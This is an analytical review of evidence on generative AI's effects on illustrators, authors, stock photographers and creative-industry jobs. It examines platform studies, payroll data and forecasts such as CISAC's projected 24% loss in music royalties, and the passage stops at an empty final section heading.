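DeviantArt, another large art site, launched an image generator, DreamUp, on 11 November 2022. At first, the site included every artwork in the training data unless the artist opted out. It reversed this policy after two days, but by then many artists had closed their accounts or stopped posting in protest. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, compared 4,388 digital artists who didn't use AI with 559 artists who made jewellery, dolls and other crafts by hand. After the launch, the digital artists published 21% fewer works than expected. Lin's other methods gave falls of 10% to 19%, and the main estimate ranges from 6%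 to 34% once sampling error is included.

All of Lin's artists had appeared in DeviantArt's daily selection of featured work. Kim and colleagues argue that samples like this overstate the average effect, because on Pixiv the most productive illustrators cut back most while the least productive half posted more. This probably explains part of the gap between the studies. But productive artists aren't necessarily popular, and even the top 1% on Pixiv reduced their uploads by less than Lin's main estimate.

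DeviantArt's artists also had a grievance against the site itself, which seems to have affected where they posted. Lin matched 1,467 of them to their Instagram accounts. The digital artists in this group published 24% fewer works on DeviantArt, but their posting on Instagram didn't change significantly. The margin of error for Instagram runs from an 18% fall to an 8% rise, so they may have made slightly less art, but they seem mostly to have changed where they showed it. Judging by likes and comments on Instagram, the pictures they withheld from DeviantArt were no better or worse than the rest.

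Lin found no clear loss of attention. Views and downloads per work did not fall, and favourites, the closest equivalent to Pixiv's bookmarks, fell by an estimated 6%, with a range from a 21% fall to a 12% rise. The digital artists averaged more than 6,000 followers each, which let many viewers reach their work without searching through AI pictures. Most illustrators on Pixiv probably lacked a following that large.

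Lin also describes two related studies. Huang, Fu and Ghose found that artists on LOFTER, a Chinese site, published 40% to 50% less after it introduced an image generator, and their output did not return to its earlier level when the site removed the generator. Peukert and colleagues studied a stock-photo site that released 25,000 pictures for AI research. Photographers whose pictures were included cut their uploads by about 40% and were more likely to leave the site, with professionals and popular photographers reacting most strongly. Photographers whose pictures were not included presumably faced the same competition from image generators, so this study gives the clearest evidence that creators withhold work because of training alone.

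### Stock images

Photographers and illustrators earn money on stock-image sites, where businesses and publishers pay to use their pictures. In December 2022, one of the largest sites began accepting AI images if sellers labelled them, but not as editorial pictures showing real brands. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) compares 1,445 ordinary search terms, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names, such as Starbucks.

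After the change, the number of active sellers rose by 88%, new images by 78% and sales by 39%, all relative to the brand names. The number of sellers offering images made without AI fell by about 23%, and sales of those images also fell. Some of these sellers may have switched to AI instead of leaving. Buyers got more variety and, by Goldberg and Lam's measure, slightly better images.

Sellers can be worse off even when the market grows. If sales rise by 39% while images rise by 78%, the average new image sells about 22% less often (1.39 ÷ 1.78). Sellers can't charge more to make up for this because the site sets prices and pays them a fixed 33% share. With 88% more sellers, sales per seller fall by about a quarter (1.39 ÷ 1.88). That average includes AI users, who can upload more images to compensate.

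The brand images are an imperfect comparison group. Before the change, 82% of new brand images sold, compared with 24% of the others, so the two markets were very different even though they had followed similar trends. Photographers who lost sales of ordinary images may also have started to photograph brands, which would increase activity in the comparison group and exaggerate the losses elsewhere.

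Losses also varied by subject. They were smaller for pictures of people, possibly because the site requires signed permission from anyone recognisable, which is harder to obtain for a generated face. In small, specialised subjects, almost all production shifted to AI, so photographers who had relied on having few rivals there lost more of that advantage than those selling portraits.

| Site | Creators studied | Compared with | Work made without AI | Audience or buyers |
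|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixiv | Illustrators active before the launch | Comic artists | Uploads down about 10% | Bookmarks per illustration down 28.5–32.4% |
| DeviantArt | Featured digital artists | Craft artists | Works published down about 21% | No clear change in views or downloads |
| Stock-image site | Sellers of ordinary pictures | Pictures of brands | Sellers down about 23% | Total sales up 39%, sales of non-AI images down |

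### Artists who adopted the tools

The artists who increased their output were mostly those who used AI. About 11% of Lin's full sample labelled at least one work as AI-generated, and the established artists among them published 55% to 60% more after DreamUp's launch. This estimate is less reliable than the one for artists who avoided AI, because Lin could guard against selection bias only by matching adopters to non-adopters by country, gender and age.

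The 11% and Pixiv's 0.49% aren't directly comparable because Lin counted anyone with at least one AI picture as an adopter, while Kim and colleagues counted only people who used AI for most of their posts. AI use on the two sites may differ less than these figures suggest.

In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (Boston University, 2025), Zhou and Lee found that artists who adopted image generators became significantly more productive, and that other artists may have rated their work more favourably. The most novel works, judged by what they depicted, became more novel over time, but the average work became less novel. A few adopters may therefore be exploring new subjects while most make more pictures of familiar ones. If so, artists who draw popular characters by hand would face most of the extra competition, which fits the loss of bookmarks on Pixiv.

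### More books and worse books

Amazon lets anyone publish an e-book at almost no cost, so language models removed the main remaining obstacle, which was writing the book. Book releases rose from 3.6 million in 2020–22 to 6.7 million in 2023–25, according to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026). Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 books through AI-detection software, which found AI text in almost no books before 2023 and in more than 60% of new ones during 2025.

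Average book quality fell as releases rose. Reimers and Waldfogel define quality as whatever makes people buy a book, and measure it mainly by how many readers leave a rating. This measure favours popular books over good ones, but average star ratings show a similar pattern. Compared with books in the same category and month, those containing AI text had about 61% fewer ratings and scored 0.2 stars lower.

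Most of this difference comes from which authors used AI. Inexperienced authors, and those whose earlier books had few readers, were more likely to use it. When the researchers compared books by the same author, the gap shrank to 35–40% of its original size. The gap also narrowed from 2023 to 2025, as the models improved.

Readers can gain even when the average book gets worse, because they can skip the bad ones. Suppose authors release 1,000 books a month and 10% are worth reading, which gives readers 100 good books. If releases triple to 3,000 and the share worth reading halves to 5%, readers have 150 good books, provided they can find them. In Reimers and Waldfogel's data, the 200 most popular releases in each category and month were no better than before, but lower-ranked releases were better.

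Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by about 7% in 2025. The estimate ranges from 3% to 10% under other assumptions about how easily readers substitute one book for another. NBER's summary describes an earlier calculation in which the lower quality of new books would have reduced surplus by 13% if the number of books had stayed the same, but the increase in releases led to a net gain of 5%. Their first draft suggested that the long-run gain could be 25% to 50%, which now looks much too optimistic as a guide to the gains so far.

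The 7% estimate is biased towards a gain because it compares all the books on sale with the human-written ones alone, using a formula in which an extra book can never make readers worse off. The formula leaves out the time people spend sorting through poor books and the annoyance of buying one by mistake, so the true gain is probably smaller, and some readers may have lost out.

### Authors' share of readers

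Established authors didn't withdraw from Amazon as some artists did from art sites. In *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, the latest version of the research, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) report that authors active before language models have increased their releases while their output without AI has stayed stable, so the extra books must contain AI text. The study tracks authors over time without a less affected comparison group, so it doesn't show how many books these authors would have written if the models had never appeared.

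Authors also have less to gain than illustrators from holding work back, because a book on Amazon earns money only if it is on sale, while a picture on Pixiv is usually a free sample.

Authors can write as much as before and still have fewer readers. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of human-written books and their usage had remained stable. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, which uses daily sales records for 14,419 mostly self-published romance, fantasy, crime and other novels released since January 2023. In a check of each book's full text, 20% of the books had more than a quarter of their text flagged as AI, and these earned only 11.3% of the revenue. Their share of sales still rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by spring 2026, while the sales share of books with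 no AI text fell to about 60%. Books with smaller amounts of AI text made up the rest.

Chakrabarty and colleagues' most striking comparison, in which the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold but revenue grew only 8.9-fold, is weak evidence about AI. The sample starts with books released in January 2023, so the first quarter has hardly any books and every later quarter adds more. Most books sell best when they are new, so revenue per book can fall without any AI or any change in how well new books sell. Suppose that 100 books are released every quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $200 in every quarter after that. By the tenth quarter, the number of books selling has risen from 100 to 1,000 but revenue has risen only from $100,000 to $280,000, so revenue per book has fallen by 72%.

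A second comparison avoids this problem by counting only revenue from pre-orders and the first 90 days after release. Among books with no AI text, revenue per book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genre groups. It rose by 35% in the remaining group, fantasy, supernatural and horror novels, where AI books arrived last and were least common. This pattern suggests that AI books took sales from human authors, but a boom in fantasy would produce the same pattern. Revenue per book also rose in 2024 before it fell, although AI books were already spreading quickly that year.

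The two book studies can both be right. Ratings reflect how many people read a book, while revenue also depends on its price. Reimers and Waldfogel also looked at all kinds of books, from travel guides to test preparation, so an average across Amazon could hide losses in popular fiction.

Readers' surplus is a poor guide to authors' income, because a small gain for readers can come with a large loss for authors. Suppose a reader would get $5.00 of enjoyment beyond the price from a human-written romance and $5.10 from an AI-generated one. She buys the AI book and is ten cents better off, but the human author loses the whole sale. The more closely AI books resemble human ones, the more sales they can take without giving readers much that is new.

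### Why uploads and bookmarks are not income

On Pixiv, new illustrations appeared less often and each attracted fewer bookmarks. Together, these declines imply that an average illustrator's new pictures collected 36% to 39% fewer bookmarks than they otherwise would have. This does not show that illustrators' income fell by the same amount.

Only 2.3% of the established illustrators on Pixiv linked to paid sites in more than half of their posts. Most of the others were probably hobbyists, or earned their living in ways that Pixiv's public data doesn't record. Those who earn through the site sell subscriptions, take paid requests or advertise their books, and they upload mainly to attract customers. An illustrator may post less because she has given up on finding customers, or because she is busy with commissions or saving her best pictures for subscribers. On DeviantArt, many artists posted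 less in protest but kept posting on Instagram.

Bookmarks are closer to income, since people have to notice an artist before they can pay her. But income could fall by less than bookmarks if existing subscribers keep paying however many AI pictures appear, and the casual viewers who drift away never intended to buy anything. It could fall by more if new illustrators depend on casual viewers to build a base of subscribers, and this loss would take years to appear. Pixiv takes a 10% commission on the subscriptions and paid requests it handles, so it has the records to test both possibilities.

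Sales records are better evidence, although they don't show what creators take home. Goldberg and Lam know whether an image has ever sold, but not how many times. Chakrabarty and colleagues measure what readers spent, before Amazon takes its cut, and count each pen name as a separate author. Neither study includes the freelance work that many authors and photographers rely on, such as the copywriting that British novelists told Collett was becoming scarce.

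## Employment and earnings in national statistics

Government surveys and payroll records measure jobs and pay directly, unlike bookmarks or book sales. Two findings from the U.S. data seem to conflict. Artists' earnings held up in the two years after ChatGPT came out, but creative industries have lost more than 200,000 jobs.

### Artists' earnings up to 2024

*AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis's analysis for the polling company Gallup, compares artistic occupations by their exposure to language models. Music directors and composers score highest, at about 0.70. Art directors score about 0.50, actors 0.18 and dancers 0.04. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' wage data for 2017 to 2024, the estimated effect of exposure on earnings was slightly positive but too small to distinguish from zero.

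Those data cover only salaried workers, so Makridis also used the American Community Survey, an annual Census Bureau survey that includes freelancers. Artists in exposed occupations earned modestly more in 2023, but part of the gain had faded by 2024. Their working hours rose more clearly. If they worked longer for about the same money, their hourly pay fell, a drop that annual earnings don't show. But hours began to rise in 2022, and ChatGPT didn't come out until the end of November that year, so something else probably started the rise.

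These results do not rule out a moderate loss. Makridis says in *Post-ChatGPT* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) that the standard errors were high, so chance could have moved the estimates a long way in either direction. The evidence on jobs is less reassuring than the evidence on pay. Makridis (2025) reports in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* that employment in the more exposed occupations grew more slowly in 2023 in some versions of the analysis.

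As in the study of Upwork freelancers, the exposure scores cover only language models, so any losses to image generators in occupations scored as less exposed could make the more exposed ones look better by comparison.

In Gallup's surveys of workers, about one in four artists used AI frequently, compared with one in five workers overall. Artists were more likely than other workers to use it for generating ideas, which fits Adobe's finding that brainstorming is among the most common uses. Gallup's artists include musicians and performers, so the share for illustrators or designers could be quite different.

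### Creative industries up to 2026

Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, counts more than 200,000 jobs lost in American creative industries over four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Film and television lost more than 100,000, nearly a third of that sector's jobs, and written publishing lost more than 70,000. That leaves perhaps 30,000 for everything else, including broadcasting, streaming and graphic design, so designers account for only a small part of the total losses.

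Both findings can be right because Makridis measured what people in an occupation earned, while Politano counted the jobs in an industry. When a studio dismisses its least experienced animators, average pay can rise, as it did in the example of marketplace writing jobs. Politano's 200,000 includes jobs lost by electricians and accountants in the industries counted, but not a job lost by an illustrator at a toy company.

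Payroll counts also miss freelancers. If a publisher dismisses its staff designer and then hires her as a freelancer, the count falls by one, although she may have as much work as before. The count doesn't change when a publisher stops commissioning a freelance illustrator.

The two analyses also cover different periods, with Makridis's data ending in 2024 and Politano's in the summer of 2026. At the rate of about 50,000 a year that Politano describes, roughly 80,000 of the jobs disappeared after Makridis's data end. The tools also improved a great deal over those years, so the earlier result is weak evidence about the later losses.

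It is much harder to say how many of the lost jobs are due to AI. Politano names consolidation in Hollywood, the movement of production abroad and competition from social media creators as other causes, and notes that newspapers and magazines have been losing jobs for decades. Politano thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every part of the digital arts is shrinking while in-person entertainment is growing. But the other causes would produce much the same split. People who watch short videos instead of films may still go to concerts, and studios can move filming abroad, but live venues have to be near their audiences.

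Palmedo, Lutes and Safner (2026), in *AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries*, found a similar decline in Census Bureau payroll records. Employment in film and sound recording, publishing and broadcasting fell by 6.0% between late 2022 and late 2024, while employment in all other industries rose by 3.9%. The two groups had moved in parallel until then, so the decline is unlikely to be the continuation of an older trend, but the comparison can't separate the effects of generative tools from those of Hollywood's other problems. Publishing includes software publishers. Design firms are missing because the industry codes group them with lawyers and consultants.

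### Young workers on American payrolls

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the largest payroll study, looks at age as well as occupation. It uses records from the payroll provider ADP. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The study ranks occupations by AI exposure and divides them into fifths.

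Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to generative AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%.

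Employers reduced their number of young workers mostly by hiring fewer of them, which didn't require dismissing anyone. Suppose a company employs 40 developers aged 22 to 25. Each year ten of them turn 26 and leave the age group, and the company hires ten 22-year-olds to replace them. If it starts hiring only seven a year, it has 37 developers in the age group after one year and 28 after four, a fall of 30%. The people affected are graduates the company would otherwise have hired.

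Layoff figures can almost entirely miss a shortage of first jobs, even a severe one. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs analysis that counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI since May 2023, only about 1,200 of them in October 2026. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) likewise suggests that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring instead of higher unemployment.

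But a general slowdown in hiring also hurts people entering the labour market most, because they need to be hired while older workers can stay in the jobs they have. Jobs exposed to AI more often require a degree, so their new entrants tend to be in their early twenties, and a slowdown would look like an AI effect in that age group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the same gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds. They also found that adjusting for how sensitive occupations are to interest rates hardly changed the result.

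Young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap to 9 points, which could plausibly be due to chance. It's hard to know which figure is better. Language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's real effect. But it may also correctly remove the effect of a separate problem, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

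Young people's employment in exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and was already falling in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. By November 2022 it had returned to its 2018–19 position relative to other work, but it then kept falling for more than three years. A simple return to normal does not explain that later decline.

The best evidence that AI is a cause of falling employment among young workers comes from records of how people use the chatbot Claude. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand whole tasks to Claude, and didn't fall in this way where people mainly use it to learn or to improve their own work. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that difference.

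Even so, the 19% probably overstates the loss across the American economy. The ADP sample has larger employers than average and more people in exposed occupations than the national surveys do. In the American Community Survey, the employment gap between young workers in the most and least exposed fifths was 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, with a plausible range from a 5.5-point loss to a 1.1-point gain. The same calculation in the ADP data gives 13.2 points, far outside that range. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) traces the difference mostly to education, health care and public administration. Few illustrators or programmers work in those sectors, so the ADP figure may be less misleading for creative work than for the economy as a whole.

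### Young developers and young artists

Software developers are among the clearest cases in the ADP data. An earlier edition found nearly 20% fewer developers aged 22 to 25 than at the peak in late 2022, according to the American think tank AEI. For a time, their base pay grew somewhat faster than that of older developers. This may partly be because firms mostly stopped hiring their lowest-paid juniors, which would raise the average. The gap among young workers remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude computer occupations.

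They also repeated the analysis with other exposure scores, including one for image generation. With each score, young workers' employment again fell by between 10% and 13% in the most exposed fifth. The image-generation result is the closest the payroll data come to measuring illustration, but it is a loose measure. The occupations most exposed to image generation include many that have nothing to do with art, and most illustrators aren't on a payroll.

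Palmedo and colleagues found that cities where employers advertised more jobs requiring AI skills tended to have fewer workers aged 22 to 24 in film, publishing and broadcasting, and that the link became stronger after late 2022. But the advertisements cover the whole information sector, including telecoms, and the median city with any such advertisements had only two in a quarter. The numbers are too small and too indirect to show that AI replaced junior staff.

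### Danish employees who use chatbots

Exposure scores can't show whether a particular employer uses AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked workers about this in a survey that received about 25,000 responses in late 2024 from people in 11 exposed occupations, including journalists, marketing professionals and software developers. They linked the answers to Danish government records of monthly earnings and hours up to December 2024.

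Chatbot users earned about 9% more than similar non-users if their employer encouraged chatbot use and about 4% more if it didn't, but they had also earned more before chatbots existed. After November 2022, earnings and hours changed by the same amount in both groups, and the study rules out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. Higher pay among AI users is therefore weak evidence that AI raised their pay.

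The finding of no effect on pay is less surprising given how little time chatbots saved. The first version of the study, by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average saving at 3%. The study could probably detect a 3% rise in earnings if employers passed on the full gain as pay, but it couldn't detect a 1.5% rise if they passed on half. Employers probably keep much of the gain, since 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time saved on other tasks at work.

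The survey covered only people working in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024, so this comparison leaves out people who had already lost their jobs. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore also followed everyone employed at the surveyed workplaces before ChatGPT's release, including those who later left. These workers' hours changed no differently where employers encouraged chatbots than elsewhere.

Jobs for young people declined in Denmark, including in software development and marketing. But firms that encouraged chatbots reduced their share of early-career staff no more than other firms did. At most, firms' own use of chatbots could explain 0.14 percentage points of the total fall of about 0.6 points in the early-career share. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that the economy or hiring freezes in anticipation of AI may explain the rest.

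This conclusion is weaker for hiring than for pay. In workplaces without a chatbot initiative, 41% of workers had used a chatbot and 7% used one daily. Daily use was 18% where the employer only encouraged it, and 28% where the employer also provided a chatbot and training. If daily users needed 10% fewer colleagues' hours to get the same work done, the difference between workplaces with and without an initiative would be only 1% to 2%, too small for the study to detect.

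A client's use of AI can also hurt a firm that doesn't use it. If a shop starts writing its own advertisements with ChatGPT, the local agency may stop hiring juniors whatever its own policy on chatbots, and comparing agencies by whether they encourage chatbots won't show why. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such spillovers were small, partly on the grounds that 99.5% of non-users said AI hadn't affected their earnings. But the survey covered only people in work, so it missed anyone who never got a first job in marketing.

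### How small an effect the data could show

A finding of no effect is weak evidence if the data are too imprecise to reliably detect a large one. By a common rule of thumb, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error. The table applies this rule to the published margins of error.

| Data | Comparison | Result | Smallest effect the data would probably detect |
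|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, to June 2026 | Jobs for ages 22–25, most and least exposed fifths of occupations | 18 points lower | about 10 points |
| ADP, to June 2026 | Jobs for ages 35–40, same occupations | no difference | about 9 points |
| American Community Survey, 2022–2024 | Jobs for the youngest workers, same occupations | 2 points lower, not significant | about 5 points |
| Danish records, to December 2024 | Earnings of chatbot users and non-users | no difference | about 3% |

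The ADP data could therefore have missed a 5% loss among experienced workers. The Danish estimates for single occupations, such as journalism, are much less precise than the average for all 11 occupations, so they could also have missed a loss of a few percent among journalists.

Many of the losses that creatives report would be too small for these studies to detect. A novelist who earns a fifth of her income from copywriting and loses a fifth of that copywriting is 4% worse off. Of the studies in the table, only the Danish one is precise enough to detect an average loss of that size, and it doesn't cover novelists. Writing jobs on freelance marketplaces fell by much more, but payroll data leave out that kind of work.

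### Newer figures for programmers, designers and writers

Programmers are a large enough group to track in ordinary household surveys. In *AI and Coder Employment*, US Federal Reserve Board economists Crane and Soto (2026) found that employment in programming-heavy occupations has grown much more slowly since ChatGPT came out. Slower growth in the industries that employ programmers didn't explain this, which suggests that the change was specific to the occupation. The Decoder reports that the growth rate nearly halved and that these occupations employ about 3.7% of American workers.

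Employment of programmers is still growing, however. This is compatible with the fall in employment among young developers in the ADP data, because firms can add experienced programmers while hiring fewer beginners. Firms may be getting more work out of the juniors they already have, as Teutloff and colleagues suggested when they found fewer freelance jobs for beginners.

The most recent evidence on graphic designers is mostly second-hand. Wilkins reports that the Goldman Sachs analysis named graphic design and marketing among the job markets that have weakened most, alongside customer service and technology. As recently as August 2026, the bank had described AI's effects as limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. Neither statement gives the size of the loss among designers. Politano describes the recent fall in graphic design jobs as unusual after years of stability, so a long-term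 trend is unlikely to explain it.

The evidence on writers is mixed. Written publishing in America lost more than 70,000 jobs in four years, but it was already shrinking and employs many people who don't write. In Denmark, journalists who used chatbots did no better or worse than those who didn't, although the data end in 2024 and the estimate for journalists is imprecise.

Evidence from outside the United States and Denmark is more limited. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found less hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the UK too. The UK culture department's employment figures are too volatile to show whether the same is true of British creatives.

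These data show a loss of entry-level work among salaried programmers and young people in office jobs exposed to AI, although its size and the part AI played remain uncertain. A similar loss among illustrators would barely appear. Young illustrators usually start with small commissions, such as a spot drawing for a magazine, and when an art director generates that drawing instead, no employer records an unfilled vacancy.

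## Whether the findings support forecasts of job and income loss

Forecasts for creative work are often far more exact than the employment data behind them allow. One well-known forecast is that music creators will lose 24% of their income by 2028, and another is that 204,000 American entertainment jobs will be lost within three years. Organisations that represent creative workers commissioned both, and both depend heavily on the judgement of people in the industry.

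### The 24% forecast

CISAC is a confederation of 228 societies that collect royalties for songwriters, screenwriters, visual artists and other authors. In its press release *Global economic study shows human creators' future at risk from generative AI* (2024), CISAC announced that 24% of music creators' revenue and 21% of film, television and online video creators' revenue was at risk by 2028. The figures come from *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024), which the consultancy PMP Strategy produced for CISAC.

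For music, the consultants started with the €11.8 billion that collecting societies took in during 2023. They extended past growth to estimate €15.8 billion in 2028 without generative AI, then assumed AI music would take a percentage of each source of royalties.

| Source of music royalties | 2028 without AI | Share assumed lost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming, social media and games | €6.9bn | 30% | €2.1bn |
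| TV and radio | €3.5bn | 22% | €0.8bn |
| Live and background music | €4.2bn | 21% | €0.9bn |
| CDs and video | €0.4bn | 21% | €0.1bn |
| Other | €0.7bn | almost none | almost none |
| Total (parts don't add up exactly because of rounding) | €15.8bn | 24% | €3.8bn |

The percentages in the third column determine the result, and halving all of them would halve the loss to 12%. PMP Strategy estimated them from interviews and workshops with collecting societies and industry experts, and checked its assumptions with the societies and CISAC, which was already campaigning for AI companies to pay creators. The interviewees came from 21 collecting societies and eight technology organisations, among others. They know how royalties work, but the estimates are not measurements of how much human composers lose for each euro that AI music earns.

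The 24% is a shortfall against the projected €15.8 billion, not a fall from today's income. Subtracting €3.8 billion leaves €12.0 billion, slightly more than the societies collected in 2023, although inflation would make it worth less. UN News (2026) nevertheless wrote that music creators could see their revenues "fall by 24 per cent". Because it was reporting on a review of cultural policy by UNESCO, the UN's culture agency, the figure looked like a second forecast that agreed with the first. The review's principal editor explained in Creatives Unite's *We Need A Stronger Recognition Of Culture In International Frameworks* that the review quotes the CISAC study, so the two count as one piece of evidence. UNESCO's own figure, that 79% of cultural professionals see AI as a threat to their livelihoods, is a measure of what people fear, not a forecast.

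Royalty data are now available for two years of the forecast period. CISAC's *Global Collections Report* (2025) puts music collections in 2024 at €12.59 billion, slightly above the €12.4 billion that PMP Strategy had projected without any AI. *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen* (Schlinger, 2026) reports that collections across all kinds of work rose by about 11% in 2025, helped by a special boost at the MLC, an American body that collects streaming royalties. If music grew at the same rate, it reached about €14.0 billion, against a projected €13.2 billion without AI. Music needed to grow by only about 5% to reach that projection, so it would have done so even if slightly more than half of the 11% rise was temporary.

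These results are only weak evidence against the forecast, because PMP Strategy expected €4 billion of the €10 billion total loss to occur in 2028 alone, and royalties might have grown even faster without AI. A better test is the study's prediction that creators' share of streaming revenue would fall from 8.2% in 2023 to 7.5% in 2025, which collecting societies and streaming services could check.

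The audiovisual forecast is harder to check. Only about €0.1 billion of the €4.5 billion loss would come out of royalties the societies collect. Most of the rest comes from assuming that screenwriters and directors each receive 4–5% of the world's production budgets, and that AI will reduce the screenwriters' share by 20% and the directors' by 15%. Translators who write dubbing and subtitles would lose 56%. Translation is among the hardest-hit kinds of work on freelance marketplaces, but the measured losses there are far smaller. The study makes no forecast for illustrators, novelists or programmers.

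CISAC's 2025 report also misleadingly describes another of the study's figures, the growth of the market for AI-generated music and video to €64 billion, as a transfer of value from creators to technology companies. PMP Strategy estimated creators' annual loss at about €8.5 billion, and nearly half of the €64 billion is revenue on social media platforms, most of which never went to the creators in the study.

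### What executives expected

The forecast of 204,000 jobs comes from CVL Economics' *Future Unscripted* (2024), a survey of 300 executives and managers in six entertainment industries in late 2023. The Animation Guild and the Concept Art Association were among the groups that commissioned it, and NAB Amplify reported they meant to use it in contract negotiations. Three quarters of respondents said generative tools had already helped cut or merge jobs. According to Future Timeline (2024), almost two thirds expected more cuts or mergers in the next three years, and the estimate covers payroll jobs but not freelancers.

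According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), a job counts as disrupted when a significant number of its tasks are merged, replaced or eliminated. A storyboard artist who keeps her job while software takes over half her tasks would be counted among the 204,000 disrupted jobs. Animation Magazine's *Animation Guild Co-Commissioned Study on AI Jobs Impact Demands Urgent Attention* (2024) reports a forecast of 118,500 disrupted jobs in film, television and animation by 2026, or 21.4% of the total.

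It is mostly coincidence that CVL's forecast seems remarkably accurate now that 2026 is almost over. By Politano's count of American payrolls, creative industries had lost more than 200,000 jobs, over 100,000 of them in film and television. The count included jobs lost for any reason, over four years that began more than a year before the survey. Over 70,000 of the losses were in written publishing, whereas CVL's forecast covered film, television, music and games. Even the film figures describe different groups of workers. CVL's 118,500 jobs were 21.4% of the sector, which implies about 554,000 workers, while Politano's loss of over 100,000 jobs was "nearly a third", which implies a little over 300,000. The executives were right that jobs would disappear, but the match doesn't show that AI caused the losses.

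The entertainment executives surveyed also rated entry-level staff as being at high risk, which agrees with later payroll data on young workers in exposed occupations. They expected writers to fare better in the near term. That forecast has not held up well for freelance copywriters, though the executives were probably thinking of scriptwriters.

Companies' reports of job cuts they have already made don't give a stable number either. Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 American job cuts that companies blamed on AI in the first half of 2026. The Goldman Sachs analysis that Wilkins cites counted about 1,200 in October. At those rates, the yearly totals would be more than 200,000 and about 14,000. The two counts may use different rules, but layoffs also vary a lot from month to month,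 and executives choose which reason to give.

Some forecasts don't give a date by which they can be checked. McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production* suggests that AI could redistribute up to $60 billion of annual revenue within five years of mass adoption, but nobody can say when those five years begin. In the same article, several executives said that AI output wasn't yet good enough to be seriously disruptive.

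### Exposure scores as predictions

Analysts who use AI exposure to forecast job losses usually go wrong when they move from tasks to jobs. Suppose a designer spends 40% of her time on exposed tasks, meaning AI could halve the time they take. This saves her 20% of her hours, so a forecast that 40% of design jobs will disappear is already double what the time saving implies. If competition then lowers prices by 20% and the price elasticity of demand is 1, clients order 25% more work, and designers as a group work as many hours as before.

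Exposure scores have been more useful for ranking text-based work than image work. Translation scores high, and translators have lost work on marketplaces. Young Americans in the most exposed occupations have also lost ground to those in the least exposed. Scores that cover only language models fail badly for image work, as Siddiq and Zhang's score of 0 for graphic design shows.

The scores are much worse at predicting the size of employment effects. For 2022 to 2024, the employment gap among young workers was about six times as large in ADP's payroll records as in the American Community Survey, and a forecaster could have used either figure.

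### Scaling up a result

A sound study can lead to a bad forecast when someone applies its result to a larger group. A trial in which writers finish 40% sooner doesn't measure how many articles clients will order. PMP Strategy expected AI music to bring in about €11.4 billion from streaming in 2028 and assumed that €10 billion of that would be taken from human work. On the stock-image site that Goldberg and Lam studied, total sales rose by 39% after AI images arrived, so the AI images must have sold more than the other sellers lost. The human sellers were still worse off, but a forecast that counted every AI sale as a lost human sale would have overstated their losses.

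Early adopters are also a poor guide to everyone else. Suppose 20 of every 100 clients start using ChatGPT in its first year and halve their orders for copywriting, so total orders fall by 10%. If the other 80 did the same, orders would fall by 50%. But the first 20 probably adopted early because they bought simple product descriptions, and if the other 80 later cut their orders by only 15%, the total fall would be 22%. The CVL survey had this problem too, since it classed 72% of the firms as early adopters.

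Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch. That figure includes people who use a chatbot for recipes and homework, so it doesn't show how many art directors have used AI instead of commissioning work.

A single platform can differ from the wider economy just as much. Applying the 21% fall in marketplace posts to all writing would assume that novelists and salaried copywriters lose work as fast as people selling $50 blog posts. The CISAC figure is similarly limited because PMP Strategy counted only royalties that pass through collecting societies as music creators' revenue. A songwriter who earns half her income from these royalties and half from teaching would lose 12% of her total income under the 24% forecast.

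### Paid projects given to AI agents

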